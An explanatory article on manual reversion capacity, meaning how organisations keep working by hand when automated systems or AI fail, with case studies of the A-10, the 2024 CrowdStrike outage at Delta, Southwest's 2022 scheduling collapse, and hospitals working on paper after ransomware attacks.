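# Manual Reversion Capacity in Organisations That Depend on Automated Systems and AI

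## What manual reversion is and how an organisation loses it

In aviation, manual reversion means flying an aircraft by direct mechanical control after its powered controls have failed. More broadly, it means an organisation's return to human work when an automated system breaks down, is attacked or is deliberately taken out of use. Examples include nurses writing charts on paper because the hospital network is down and programmers carrying on without their AI assistant. An organisation's reversion capacity is how much of its normal work it can do without the system, how well, and for how long.

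The best-known aircraft example is the A-10, a US Air Force ground-attack plane. Hydraulic power normally moves its control surfaces. If the hydraulics fail, the pilot can switch to a mechanical linkage that runs from the control stick to the surfaces. The A-10 pilot Kim Campbell calls this flying on "cranks and cables" in Hush-Kit's *Flying & Fighting in the A-10 Thunderbolt II* (2021). Campbell had to do it over Iraq in 2003. According to Air University's *Combat damage*, an official photograph caption, enemy fire had shot out the hydraulics, and Campbell flew on in manual reversion instead of ejecting.

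Manual reversion requires practised pilots as well as cables. Gray (1982), in *Manual Reversion Flight Control System for A-10 Aircraft*, reported that the Air Force considered the mode too dangerous to teach in the real aircraft. New pilots learned about it in the classroom and tried it in the air only later, and then very little. Gray put twelve combat-ready pilots, all with some experience of the mode in flight, through 24 simulator flights each, some with a complete hydraulic failure and some with a milder one. The pilots averaged 0.83 crashes each in manual reversion in the first six flights and 0.08 in the last six. Nobody crashed after the milder failure. Gray did not test the crash counts statistically, but practice is the obvious explanation because the simulated backup did not change.

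Some designers leave out the manual backup. *Flying Control Units* (1975) describes the Hawk, a jet whose designers chose early to use hydraulic controls "without manual reversion". That can be a sound choice if a second powered system backs up the first. An organisation can make the same choice about its own work, but it may also end up without manual reversion when nobody has decided to give it up.

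### What reversion capacity consists of

Government agencies already apply the aviation phrase to organisations. In *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises companies that run operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment) to practise manual operation, because the ability to "revert to manual controls" is vital just after an incident.

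To revert to manual work, an organisation needs enough people who can still do the work by hand. They need a downtime procedure, which is the written instructions for working while the system is unavailable. They also need working tools and materials, such as blank forms, hand tools and valves that still turn, and a copy of the records that they can open when the network is down. Plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another, so a full shift of experienced clerks can do little without the customer list.

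Somebody on duty must also have the authority to order the switch to manual operation. This matters most when the system is still running. According to the American Hospital Association (2026), CISA's 2026 initiative CI Fortify includes disconnecting from business and third-party networks before an attack reaches the equipment. A night supervisor will probably hesitate to disconnect a working system as a precaution unless someone has decided beforehand when to do so.

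Manual reversion capacity depends partly on how soon manual work can start. It also depends on endurance, which is how long staff can keep working manually before quality falls, supplies run out or they become exhausted.

### Coverage and backlog

The core of this fits into two formulas. Let D be the demand that arrives on a normal day, N the number of qualified staff at work, and h the number of cases each can finish in a day without the system. Coverage, the share of normal demand that staff can handle, is

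C = N × h / D

and while coverage is below 1 the backlog grows each day by

D − N × h.

After t days the backlog is therefore (D − N × h) × t. If staff lose the first τ days waiting for someone to authorise manual work, the backlog is larger by N × h × τ, the work they could have done in that time. Once the system is back, it must process D new cases a day as well as the backlog. If it can process S cases a day, the number of days it needs to catch up is the backlog divided by (S − D). An organisation that runs its system close to capacity may take longer to recover than the outage lasted.

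All this assumes that work can wait, which is true of most insurance claims but not of emergency patients. Patients in the uncovered share of D have to travel to another hospital or are treated too late.

The value of h should count only work done correctly. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) defines a worker's skill as unaided throughput of correct work, so slowness, mistakes and rework all lower it. The difference between total output and correct output is easy to miss when the lost system checked other work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that code can compile even when the scanners that look for faults in it have failed. Production then continues at full volume, but more errors get through.

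N needs the same care, because a headcount can hide a shortage at one step. When work passes through several people, the step with the lowest coverage limits the pace of the whole process. Gan and Gan give an example from academic publishing, where no system had failed. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8 percent. The list of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9 percent, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

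### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of how automation erodes skill. It mainly covers industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers see human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Their work now includes the hardest cases, without the easy, constant work that used to prepare them for those cases.

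Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while novices make it swing around the target. Fine timing deteriorates with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now control the plant as a novice would. It is then hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction a moment earlier. The operator's knowledge of the plant also declines, because people quickly retrieve only what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens.

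An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over in a hurry does not have that time. Since a takeover usually means that something is wrong, the operator also needs more skill than average, but disuse has left them with less.

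Watching the machine doesn't keep people ready either. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display on which little happened for more than about half an hour. Written procedures cannot cover every fault, and it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Operators who have practised on computer-generated displays may also lose those displays in an emergency. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where managers find that laughable, practice on a simulator. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene in them.

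*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's experiments, and Bainbridge noted some of its limits. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant can do it automatically and nobody has to take over. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice. Much of the difficulty comes from time pressure, and people can be impressive problem solvers without it, so the argument applies more strongly to a control room than to an office where a file can wait until tomorrow. The point about knowledge seems to hold with or without time pressure, although tests on airline pilots have shown that some skills fade faster than others.

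An organisation may foresee all this and still let the skill decline. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker to find errors and decides how much human practice to pay for. The better the checker, the fewer additional errors extra human skill catches while the checker works, so the less practice is worth paying for. In their numerical illustration, the best checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent. The organisation that has it keeps up no routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff detect 21.5 percent of errors, against 75.0 percent in the organisation with the weakest checker. These figures come from a model and don't describe a real firm, but they show that low manual skill need not be a sign of carelessness.

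Singh and colleagues reach a related result. In their model, keeping workers involved reduces output today because the AI does the task better, and workers can take the skill they preserve to another employer. Involvement can be greatest when the AI is moderately reliable and makes enough errors for people to learn from them, which recalls Bainbridge's remark about frequent alarms.

### Newcomers, staff cuts, discarded equipment and growth

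Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. In medical education, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, define deskilling as the loss of skills a person once had and never-skilling as a failure to develop essential competencies in the first place. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the terms together, and adds that a clinician with long general experience may be weak on a particular kind of case. Even an experienced worker could therefore be never-skilled in a new task if they had an AI system for it from the start.

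Deskilled staff need practice, while never-skilled staff need to learn the task from the beginning, which is possible only if someone who can teach it is still there. Never-skilling is also harder to notice, because there is no earlier performance to compare with. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that when juniors lose the work that forms judgement, the gap stays invisible until a new kind of problem turns up.

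It is unclear how common never-skilling is. Monnerat cautions in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is lacking, and calls never-skilling a risk model and a research agenda. The evidence from schools is firmer. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but scored lower after it was removed than classmates who had never used it.

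The other losses can be explained without psychology. Staff cuts reduce N, and they are often the saving that justified the system. An employer can make the same cut slowly by not replacing people who retire. Organisations discard forms and equipment because storage costs money and nobody has used them for years. A stored form can also become useless when the process it belongs to changes and nobody updates it. Volume grows because automation makes each case cheaper to handle, so the staff who once handled all the demand could now handle only a fraction of it manually, even with their skills intact.

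These losses multiply. If staff numbers fall to a fraction a of their old level and unaided output per person falls to a fraction b, while demand grows by a factor g, coverage falls to a × b / g of its old level. Together, the three changes can leave very little coverage, even if each looks tolerable to the department responsible for it.

Official advice tends to concentrate on skill. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment manually. Beside that warning, it lists educating personnel as the remedy. Education can raise h, but it does not help when a shift is too small or the volume of work has outgrown the shift.

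### Short outages, long outages and permanent removal

A short outage lasts hours or a few days, and everyone expects the system to come back. Staff can postpone work that is not urgent, work overtime and push themselves harder than usual, so h may temporarily exceed the level they could sustain. Much of the loss comes from the delay before manual work begins and from any weakness in the skills staff have on the first day, since they have no time to improve them.

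In a long outage, the outcome depends on how long an organisation can sustain manual work. CISA's CI Fortify guidance asks infrastructure operators to plan for isolated operation "for weeks to months", as Cybersecurity Dive reports, and to practise the transition to manual work in case isolation fails. Over such a period forms run out, people fall ill, and postponed work becomes urgent. But staff also regain skill as they do the work. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation that had neglected its staff starts rebuilding their skills at once, and within ten periods it has narrowed the gap in detection from more than 50 percentage points to 6.

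That recovery comes too late to catch the errors missed in the meantime. Gan and Gan model future capacity as the present capacity that survives plus the new practice and training that have taken effect. Suppose training takes four periods to take effect and 10 percent of capability disappears each period. The existing stock must then survive three rounds of loss, so an organisation that needs 1 unit left must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372, and a promise to retrain people when the need arises does not provide that margin.

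When a system is removed permanently, it will not come back to clear the backlog. The organisation has to raise N × h to meet D, through hiring and retraining, or take on less work. If it chose to remove the system, it can set the date and keep the old system running beside the manual work until staff can manage alone, which it could not do in an outage. If a supplier withdraws the system without notice, the first weeks resemble those of any long outage, but the organisation cannot wait for the system to return.

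## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to Falcon, a security program, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The American company CrowdStrike sells Falcon to large organisations to detect attacks on their computers. Airlines stopped flying for several hours, hospitals postponed surgery, and some clinics went back to pen and paper. The outage was short for most organisations, but Delta Air Lines needed almost a week to return to normal, even though it said it had enough pilots and flight attendants.

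### How one file disabled so many machines

Falcon runs a small program, the sensor, on each computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensors files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour, so that the sensors can detect new methods of attack without a new version of the software. These rules are separate from Falcon's AI models. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed for months, because in the tests and the first live files the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the 21st value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed that value. The sensor read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

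Such a mistake does limited harm if it reaches a small group of machines first. CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages, and gave customers more control over the timing, only after the outage. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the 8.5 million affected devices were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The effects were widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

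CrowdStrike had a fix within hours, but affected computers tended to crash repeatedly before they could download it. The sensor's driver loads early in start-up so that it is running before any malware can start, and the crash therefore came early too. According to GeekWire, somebody had to start the computer in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. Each repair took ten minutes at most, according to ABC News (2024), but a technician had to go from computer to computer.

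IT departments thus had to revert to manual work themselves. They normally update thousands of machines from one desk, but now they had to handle each one individually. Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta* reports that Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. If each took the full ten minutes, that would be about 6,700 hours of work, or nearly three days for a hundred people working around the clock. Across all customers, about 99 percent of sensors were back online by 29 July.

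### Delta, United and American

American Airlines had largely recovered by Friday evening and cancelled only 51 mainline flights on Saturday, according to Travel Weekly. United had a worse weekend, with nearly 1,500 cancellations from the start of the outage, but by late Monday morning it had cancelled only 17 of that day's flights, according to Fortune (2024).

Delta's cancellations rose after the repairs had begun. The airline cancelled 32 percent of its flights on Friday and 36 percent on Sunday, according to CIO Dive. On Monday it cancelled another 1,160 flights, almost 30 percent (Webster, 2024, *Southwest’s crisis 2 years ago should have been a warning to Delta*). Cancellations halved on Tuesday, and Thursday was the first normal day. Delta's securities filing puts the total at about 7,000 flights over five days (reproduced in Board Cybersecurity, 2024).

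Slow repairs do not fully explain this. Delta's chief information officer, Rahul Samant, told staff that most Windows applications were running again in time for the first flight from Atlanta, at about 7:30 on Friday morning. Yamanouchi (2024), in *Why Delta was hit so hard by the global IT outage*, reports that the gate management application at Atlanta took a couple of hours longer. The system that Delta could not get back to normal was the crew tracker, which had more than 2,000 items in its queue.

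### Why Delta could not match crews to flights by hand

A crew tracker records where pilots and flight attendants are and which flights they are due to work, so that every flight has a full crew. If an airline cancels a flight, the crew does not reach the city where its next flight starts. A scheduler then has to find replacements who are nearby and still within the legal limit on working hours, and may also have to cover the flights those replacements were due to work.

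A flight cannot leave without its full crew. Yamanouchi describes crew members who reached the gate, waited hours for colleagues and then reached their limit for hours on duty ("timed out"). One passenger said the pilot had sat on the aircraft for ten hours and timed out by the time the rest of the crew arrived. Delta then lost that crew for the day, and neither they nor the aircraft reached the next city.

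A scheduler with a telephone can probably reassign the crew for one flight. On the Friday alone, Delta and its regional partners cancelled more than 1,200 flights. If each had a crew of six, that made over 7,000 assignments to revise, not counting the same crews' later flights. The assignments also depend on one another, because moving a pilot to fill one gap may leave another. By the time a team has worked out a plan on paper, more flights have changed and part of the plan no longer works. Kathleen Bangs, a former airline pilot and spokesperson for the flight-tracking company FlightAware, told Webster that some Delta pilots were in position and ready to fly but could not get into the scheduling system or were not recognised by it.

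The backlog also fed itself. The basic backlog formula, (D − N × h) × t, treats the amount of new work as fixed, but in crew scheduling, work left undone creates more work. Let B be the number of changes waiting and k the number of further changes that each of them causes in a day. If D counts only the changes that arrive from outside, the backlog grows each day by

D + k × B − N × h.

Even if schedulers can keep up with D, the backlog will still grow once B exceeds (N × h − D) / k. Suppose they can handle 1,000 changes a day (N × h), 600 new ones arrive each day (D), and every two waiting changes cause one more each day (k = 0.5). The threshold is then 800. A backlog of 700 falls to 650 the next day, but one of 1,200 rises to 1,400. These invented numbers illustrate how an airline can get its computers running again and still fall further behind.

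Delta responded by increasing its capacity to process changes. It built more copies of the crew tracker on Friday and Saturday. View from the Wing's *Delta Air Lines Meltdown*, which draws on a leaked transcript of a staff video, reports five parallel systems. Delta told employees that by Tuesday the queue had shrunk by 75 percent in 36 hours and the number of open pilot trips had fallen by nearly half in a day. In its statement on Monday, Delta wrote that the crew system was taking "the most time and manual support to synchronize". This manual work was meant to make the software match actual operations again, and Delta did not try to run the airline without the software.

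### Southwest in December 2022

A winter storm had caused a similar failure at Southwest Airlines nineteen months earlier, and the airline's schedulers did resort to paper. Watterson (2023), its chief operating officer, gave the company's account to the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. The storm almost closed Denver and Chicago Midway, Southwest's two largest stations and the home bases of a quarter of its flight crews. Crews generally worked three-day sequences of flights, so when a crew could not start, its later flights also had no crew.

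The crew-scheduling software never stopped working, but Southwest was cancelling flights shortly before departure and schedulers could not keep the crew records up to date. Without current records, the software could not reassign crew members. The company's chief executive later said the software was trying to solve problems that were already in the past.

*Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Murray, 2023), testimony by the president of the pilots' union, cites a message in which Watterson told staff that schedulers had to route crews with pencil and paper. The system had lost track of some crew members, so schedulers who were already short of time had to trace them manually. This added to the calls on telephone lines where crews were already waiting for hours, and the delays got worse.

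Southwest had enough pilots. Between 1,000 and 2,500 of them a day were travelling as passengers to reach other flights, and almost all the cancelled flights had a captain and first officer when they were cancelled. Murray was not a neutral witness, since the union had been warning management about the airline's scheduling technology for years. But Watterson also testified that the volume of changes had overwhelmed the schedulers and their software.

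Southwest recovered by cutting its schedule. On 26 December it decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days and use the time to move crews and aircraft into position. It returned to a full schedule on 30 December. Murray argues that the cut at first made matters worse, because it broke up the assignments of crews who could have flown. The union counted a total of 16,700 cancellations. Southwest's purely manual coverage was probably lower than the remaining third of the schedule, because the scheduling software was still running.

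Afterwards Southwest arranged for extra staff to join the crew-recovery effort at the first sign of a backlog. Acting early matters because a few dozen additional schedulers might clear a small backlog but make no visible difference once it has grown past a certain size. Murray asked Congress to press for full-scale simulations and exercises, which would be the closest equivalent to a withdrawal drill for crew scheduling.

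Neither airline's trouble is good evidence of deskilling. Schedulers at both may have been worse at manual work than their predecessors, but nobody tested that, and the volume of changes is enough to explain the result. A month before the storm, Southwest's chief executive had said that the airline's growth "got ahead of the tools that we have". If the airline had outgrown its software, it had presumably become too large to schedule by hand long before.

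### The dispute over blame and the federal inquiry

Delta's chief executive wrote in *An update to Delta customers from CEO Ed Bastian* that the shutdown had hit a crew-tracking tool, which then could not process an unprecedented number of changes. It was also the busiest travel weekend of the summer, and with more than 90 percent of seats already booked, there was little room for passengers from cancelled flights. Delta added that about 60 percent of its most critical applications, including the backup systems, ran on Windows. The backups gave no protection because the same fault hit both them and the main systems.

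After Delta threatened to sue, CrowdStrike's lawyer, Carlinsky (2024), asked in *CrowdStrike Response to Delta Airlines* why competitors with similar problems had recovered much faster and why Delta had turned down free on-site help. Carlinsky also wrote that Delta's contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. Delta answered that the offer came after it had restored most of its critical systems, as Skift's *Delta Refutes CrowdStrike’s Claims, Says Offer of Help Came Too Late* reports. If so, more technicians would have made little difference, because they could restart computers but not work through a queue of crew changes.

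Microsoft's lawyer, Cheffo (2024), wrote in *Response to Letter Regarding CrowdStrike Outage* that Delta had refused Microsoft's help every day from 19 to 23 July, probably because its crew system ran on other suppliers' technology, such as IBM's, and not on Windows. Cheffo added that Delta, unlike its competitors, had apparently not modernised its IT. Delta replied that it had invested billions of dollars in IT, according to Singh (2024) in *Microsoft Blames Delta for Its Struggle to Recover From Global Cyber Outage*.

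All these statements come from companies that were preparing for a lawsuit. The letters and Delta's account conflict over why the crew tracker fell behind, and the public evidence does not settle whether the tracker was unusually weak or the disruption was unusually large. Carlinsky also demanded that Delta preserve its business continuity plans and any records of testing them. Those documents would be more useful here than the letters, since they might show whether Delta had ever practised scheduling crews without the system. Delta and CrowdStrike have since sued each other, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* described the litigation as still pending in June 2026.

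The US Department of Transportation did not examine that question, at least in its stated reasons for closing its inquiry into Delta. It opened the inquiry on 23 July 2024 to make sure that Delta was obeying the law and "taking care of its passengers", according to ABC News' *US opens investigation into Delta after global tech meltdown*. It later closed the inquiry without a penalty, saying that passengers had received prompt refunds, adequate help with baggage and appropriate assistance for those with disabilities, and citing the president's direction that enforcement should serve the public interest. The department told Delta to provide adequate customer service, including timely notice of the right to a refund.

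The closure is therefore not a finding that Delta's fallback arrangements were adequate. The $140 million penalty that Southwest paid over its 2022 failure also does not establish that Southwest's were inadequate, because the department imposed it for violations of consumer protection rules. Financial regulators are more concerned with continuity of service, and they drew their own lessons from the outage.

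### Hospitals

Hospitals could return to manual work more easily, because a doctor can examine a patient and write notes without a central schedule, but they still lost time. Mathews (2024), in *Doctors revert to pen and paper after CrowdStrike’s outage hits hospitals*, spoke to Rian Kabir, a trainee psychiatrist in Louisville who arrived that Friday to find every computer down. Kabir could not read patients' charts or send prescriptions electronically, and the clinic slowed down as staff wrote everything by hand.

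Some hospitals also cut demand, much as Southwest had done. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston cancelled all scheduled non-urgent surgeries, procedures and visits. Across hospitals, emergency rooms largely stayed open. Many hospital staff may have had practice working on paper. Kabir had done so a year earlier, after a cyberattack on another hospital, and thought that most people had done it at least once or twice. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that frequent failures had preserved some manual skill in hospitals, as Bainbridge argued frequent alarms do for plant operators.

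Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego made the broadest measurement, in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. They used a system they had built to detect ransomware attacks by monitoring hospitals from outside their networks. From two weeks before the outage to two weeks after it, they studied 2,232 US hospitals that use Epic's health records software. Every three hours they scanned the hospitals' internet addresses and counted how many answered. They recorded a disruption when the count differed from its recent average by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours they also queried the interfaces that outside software uses to request patient records.

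They found disruption at 759 hospitals, or 34 percent. Address scans alone found 460, records connections alone found 206, and both methods found the other 93. Four researchers then tried to work out what each of the 1,098 stopped services was for. They classed 239 as patient-facing, such as staff access to patient records, imaging and fetal monitoring. Another 169 mattered to operations, such as staff schedules, and 58 to research. The rest, more than half of the total, were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

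Most of the outages were short. Tully and colleagues report that 321 services, or 58.1 percent, recovered within six hours and that 43, or 7.8 percent, were out for more than 48 hours. These figures probably count hospitals, because the percentages fit the 553 hospitals that the address scans had picked up and not the total of 1,098 services. For the 52 health care organisations whose records connections failed, the median outage was 5.1 hours, which is approximate because checks ran only every two and a half hours.

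CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) reports the company's objection that the researchers had not confirmed with the hospitals that the systems ran Windows and CrowdStrike's software, or that a missing response meant real downtime. This objection is fair for any single case in the data but less convincing against the overall pattern, since failures of the records connections rose from an average of 6 a day before the outage to 128 on the day of the outage. Some of the 759 hospitals may have had an unrelated fault, but coincidence is unlikely to explain most of that increase.

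The scans can show which services stopped responding, but not whether a ward working on paper had blank forms, how many patients it treated or how many mistakes it made. Tully and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital might have kept using its records internally while the outside connection was down. Conversely, a clinic's desktop computers can all fail, as Kabir's did, while its public server keeps responding.

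If one hospital's computers fail, it may be able to send patients to a neighbour. On 19 July, the neighbour might have been working on paper too, and IT specialists were in demand everywhere at once. A plan that relies on outside help could therefore work in a local outage but fail in a widespread one. The study did not track patients, so it cannot show how often that happened.

The outage was also too short to test how long hospitals could sustain manual work. A hospital that is back online within six hours has probably not run out of forms or worn out its staff, and it can catch up on postponed work the following week. After a successful cyberattack, hospitals that have to use downtime procedures rely on them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*.

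## Hospitals working on paper after ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand money to unlock them. A hospital under attack often shuts down other computers too, while specialists look for the infected ones. In February 2016, a 537-bed hospital in Neuss, Germany, took its servers and computers offline for this reason. Staff kept working with pen, paper and fax and postponed high-risk procedures, according to *Cybersecurity of Hospitals*.

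A ransomware attack tests how long a hospital can keep working on paper, which the few hours of disruption in July 2024 did not. In the best available study, older Americans who were already in hospital when an attack began were more likely to die there, with about 13 additional deaths per 1,000 patients.

### One patient's stay on paper

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists 316 harms reported when hospitals were offline. The list draws on 59 published studies from 13 countries and on posts in Reddit health forums. Most of the studies are descriptive and nobody verified the Reddit posts, so the list can indicate where care fails but not how often.

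A doctor can normally see in a patient's record that they take a blood thinner. When the records are offline, staff have to ask the patient, who may be confused or in pain, or telephone a relative. If nobody mentions the drug, the surgeon may operate without knowing that the patient bleeds too easily. Allergies carry a similar risk. One of the reviewed studies found that if staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward.

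An electronic order reaches the pharmacy, the laboratory and the nurse at the same time, but staff have to carry a paper order to each of them separately. The attack may also have disabled the telephones and pagers. One clinician reported on Reddit that it took six hours to move a dying patient to comfort care and obtain orders for morphine.

Prescribing software can warn about allergies and calculate doses. Without it, doctors, pharmacists and nurses have to catch each other's mistakes. Intensive care depends heavily on dose calculations, and doctors in some cancer clinics had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory.

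Blood samples need handwritten labels, and laboratory staff in one study saw more specimens with wrong names and case numbers. If the pneumatic tubes that carry samples around the building have stopped, someone has to take the samples to the laboratory and bring the results back on foot. One Reddit post described a four-hour delay for troponin, the blood test for a heart attack.

The surgeon may be unable to see earlier scans or use the software that helps choose an implant's size. After the operation, nurses hand the patient over at each shift change with a paper chart that only one person can read at a time. Call alarms failed in some hospitals, and staff gave patients bells and whistles. Straw and colleagues cite a study of hip-fracture patients in which the share who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1 percent before a cyberattack to 3.1 percent afterwards. Pressure ulcers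 are more likely when nurses have less time to turn patients, but the figures do not establish the cause of the rise.

When a hospital works on paper, output per person can fall sharply even if everyone knows how to fill in the forms, because small delays add up. As an invented example, suppose that writing, carrying and chasing paper adds ten minutes to each order or result, and that each patient has twelve a day. A ward with 25 patients then needs 50 additional hours of work a day, or more than six extra eight-hour shifts.

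After the computers return, staff still have to enter the records they kept on paper. The hospital in Neuss had lost only a few hours of data, but it had a backlog of handwritten records, and its spokesperson expected work to take a few months to return to normal. Errors can also arise while paper and software are both in use. *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?* traced eight of the reported medication incidents it examined (11 percent) to staff using both systems for the same patient.

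Hospitals can sometimes prescribe on paper with few errors. *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack* (Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the prescriptions of 250 inpatients at a psychiatric hospital in Oberhausen that lost electronic prescribing in July 2025. The review covered two weekends of compulsory paper prescribing and the month that followed, and found two minor copying errors, neither of which noticeably affected a patient. Staff adapted quickly, but a psychiatric ward is probably an easy case, since many patients stay for weeks on the same drugs and few need an urgent scan or blood test. The review also could not count doses delayed by misplaced forms.

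### Deaths among Medicare patients

Delays like these do not necessarily increase deaths. Economists have long argued that American hospitals overtreat patients, so some of the tests and procedures that an attack prevents might have done little good. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, therefore measured deaths directly, using claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

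The team built a database of 374 ransomware attacks on US health care providers between 2016 and 2021. Of these attacks, 74 hit a total of 163 hospitals. The team compared each attacked hospital mainly with hospitals in the same state but in a different referral region, the area within which patients usually travel for specialised care. This kept state rules the same and excluded neighbouring hospitals that might have received diverted patients.

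According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*, the number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. To study deaths, the researchers concentrated on patients already in hospital when the attack began. The attack could not have affected who was in this group, whereas a hospital working on paper may well turn away its most difficult new cases.

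Patients who are in hospital on any particular day tend to be sicker than those who have recently left, because sick people stay longer. A simple comparison of the two groups would thus show a difference even without an attack. The study removes it with a second comparison. Let E be the death rate among patients in hospital on the day of the attack, and P the rate among those whose stay began in the five weeks before the attack and had already ended. With A for attacked hospitals and C for the comparison hospitals, the effect of the attack is

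(E_A − P_A) − (E_C − P_C).

The second bracket measures how much sicker the current patients would have been even without the attack. The researchers also adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other characteristics, and repeated the analysis, this time using hospitals attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group.

The in-hospital death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points with the first comparison group and 1.40 with the second, according to the appendix by Neprash and colleagues. That is 13 or 14 additional deaths per 1,000 patients. The average death rates were 3.74 and 3.64 percent, so the relative increases were 34 and 38 percent, as reported in the abstract. Based on the standard errors, the plausible range for the first estimate is roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points, so it is much more certain that the death rate rose than by how much.

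The relative figure may exaggerate how much the attack raised these patients' risk of death, because it is calculated against the average death rate for the whole sample. Before adjustment for the details of each admission, patients who were in comparison hospitals on the day of the attack were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die than those whose stays had ended. Relative to the higher death rate that patients in hospital that day would have had anyway, the increase is probably closer to a fifth or a quarter. The absolute increase is the same whichever baseline is used.

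Other figures circulate because the team discussed its results before publication. KUCB (2023), an Alaskan radio station, broadcast Neprash's estimate of 20 to 35 percent during peer review. An earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay contains similar numbers.

| Comparison hospitals | Rise in deaths, earlier draft | Rise in deaths, published version |
|---|---|---|
| Same state, another referral region | 0.77 points (20.7%) | 1.27 points (34%) |
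| Attacked at least five weeks later | 1.2 points (36.0%) | 1.40 points (38%) |

Most of the change is in the first row. The draft compared the attacked hospitals with general hospitals elsewhere in the state without further matching, while the published analysis used only those that resembled the attacked hospitals. This probably explains the higher figure. Matching reduced the differences between the groups but did not remove them. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, made up 28 percent of all unattacked hospitals in the other regions, 20 percent of the matched group and 7 percent of the attacked hospitals.

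The estimated number of deaths also rose. SecureWorld (2024) reported 42 to 67 Medicare deaths over the six years, based on the earlier work. Straw and colleagues cite 69 to 76 from the published paper. Dividing those totals by the increases in risk gives about 5,400 Medicare patients in the affected hospitals when the attacks began.

### How much of this was due to paper

The study estimates the effect of a whole attack, so its mortality figure cannot be used as the death rate for manual charting alone. Staff who switched to paper may also have lost scanners, patient monitors, infusion pumps and telephones, which practice with paper forms cannot replace.

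In other respects it may understate the danger of manual work. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* notes that nearly 75 percent of ransomware attacks on hospitals affected patient care, so the average includes some hospitals that hardly had to revert. When McGlave and colleagues looked only at the 31 attacks with news reports of diverted ambulances or delayed care, they found a larger rise in mortality, of 1.28 to 1.87 points, as one would expect if disruption caused the deaths. The draft also found no change in the number of clinicians at work. Fewer patients were arriving, so each clinician should have had more time per patient, but deaths still increased.

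A more serious difficulty is that the draft found no significant rise in deaths within 30 days, in hospital or elsewhere. The attacks may have changed where some people died. If working on paper delays discharge, patients who would have died at home or in a hospice may die on the ward, which raises in-hospital mortality without any additional deaths. But the 30-day estimates, 0.17 and 0.29 points, have margins of error of about one point in either direction, wide enough to include the draft's entire in-hospital rise. The count of 69 to 76 deaths is right only if the in-hospital deaths were additional.

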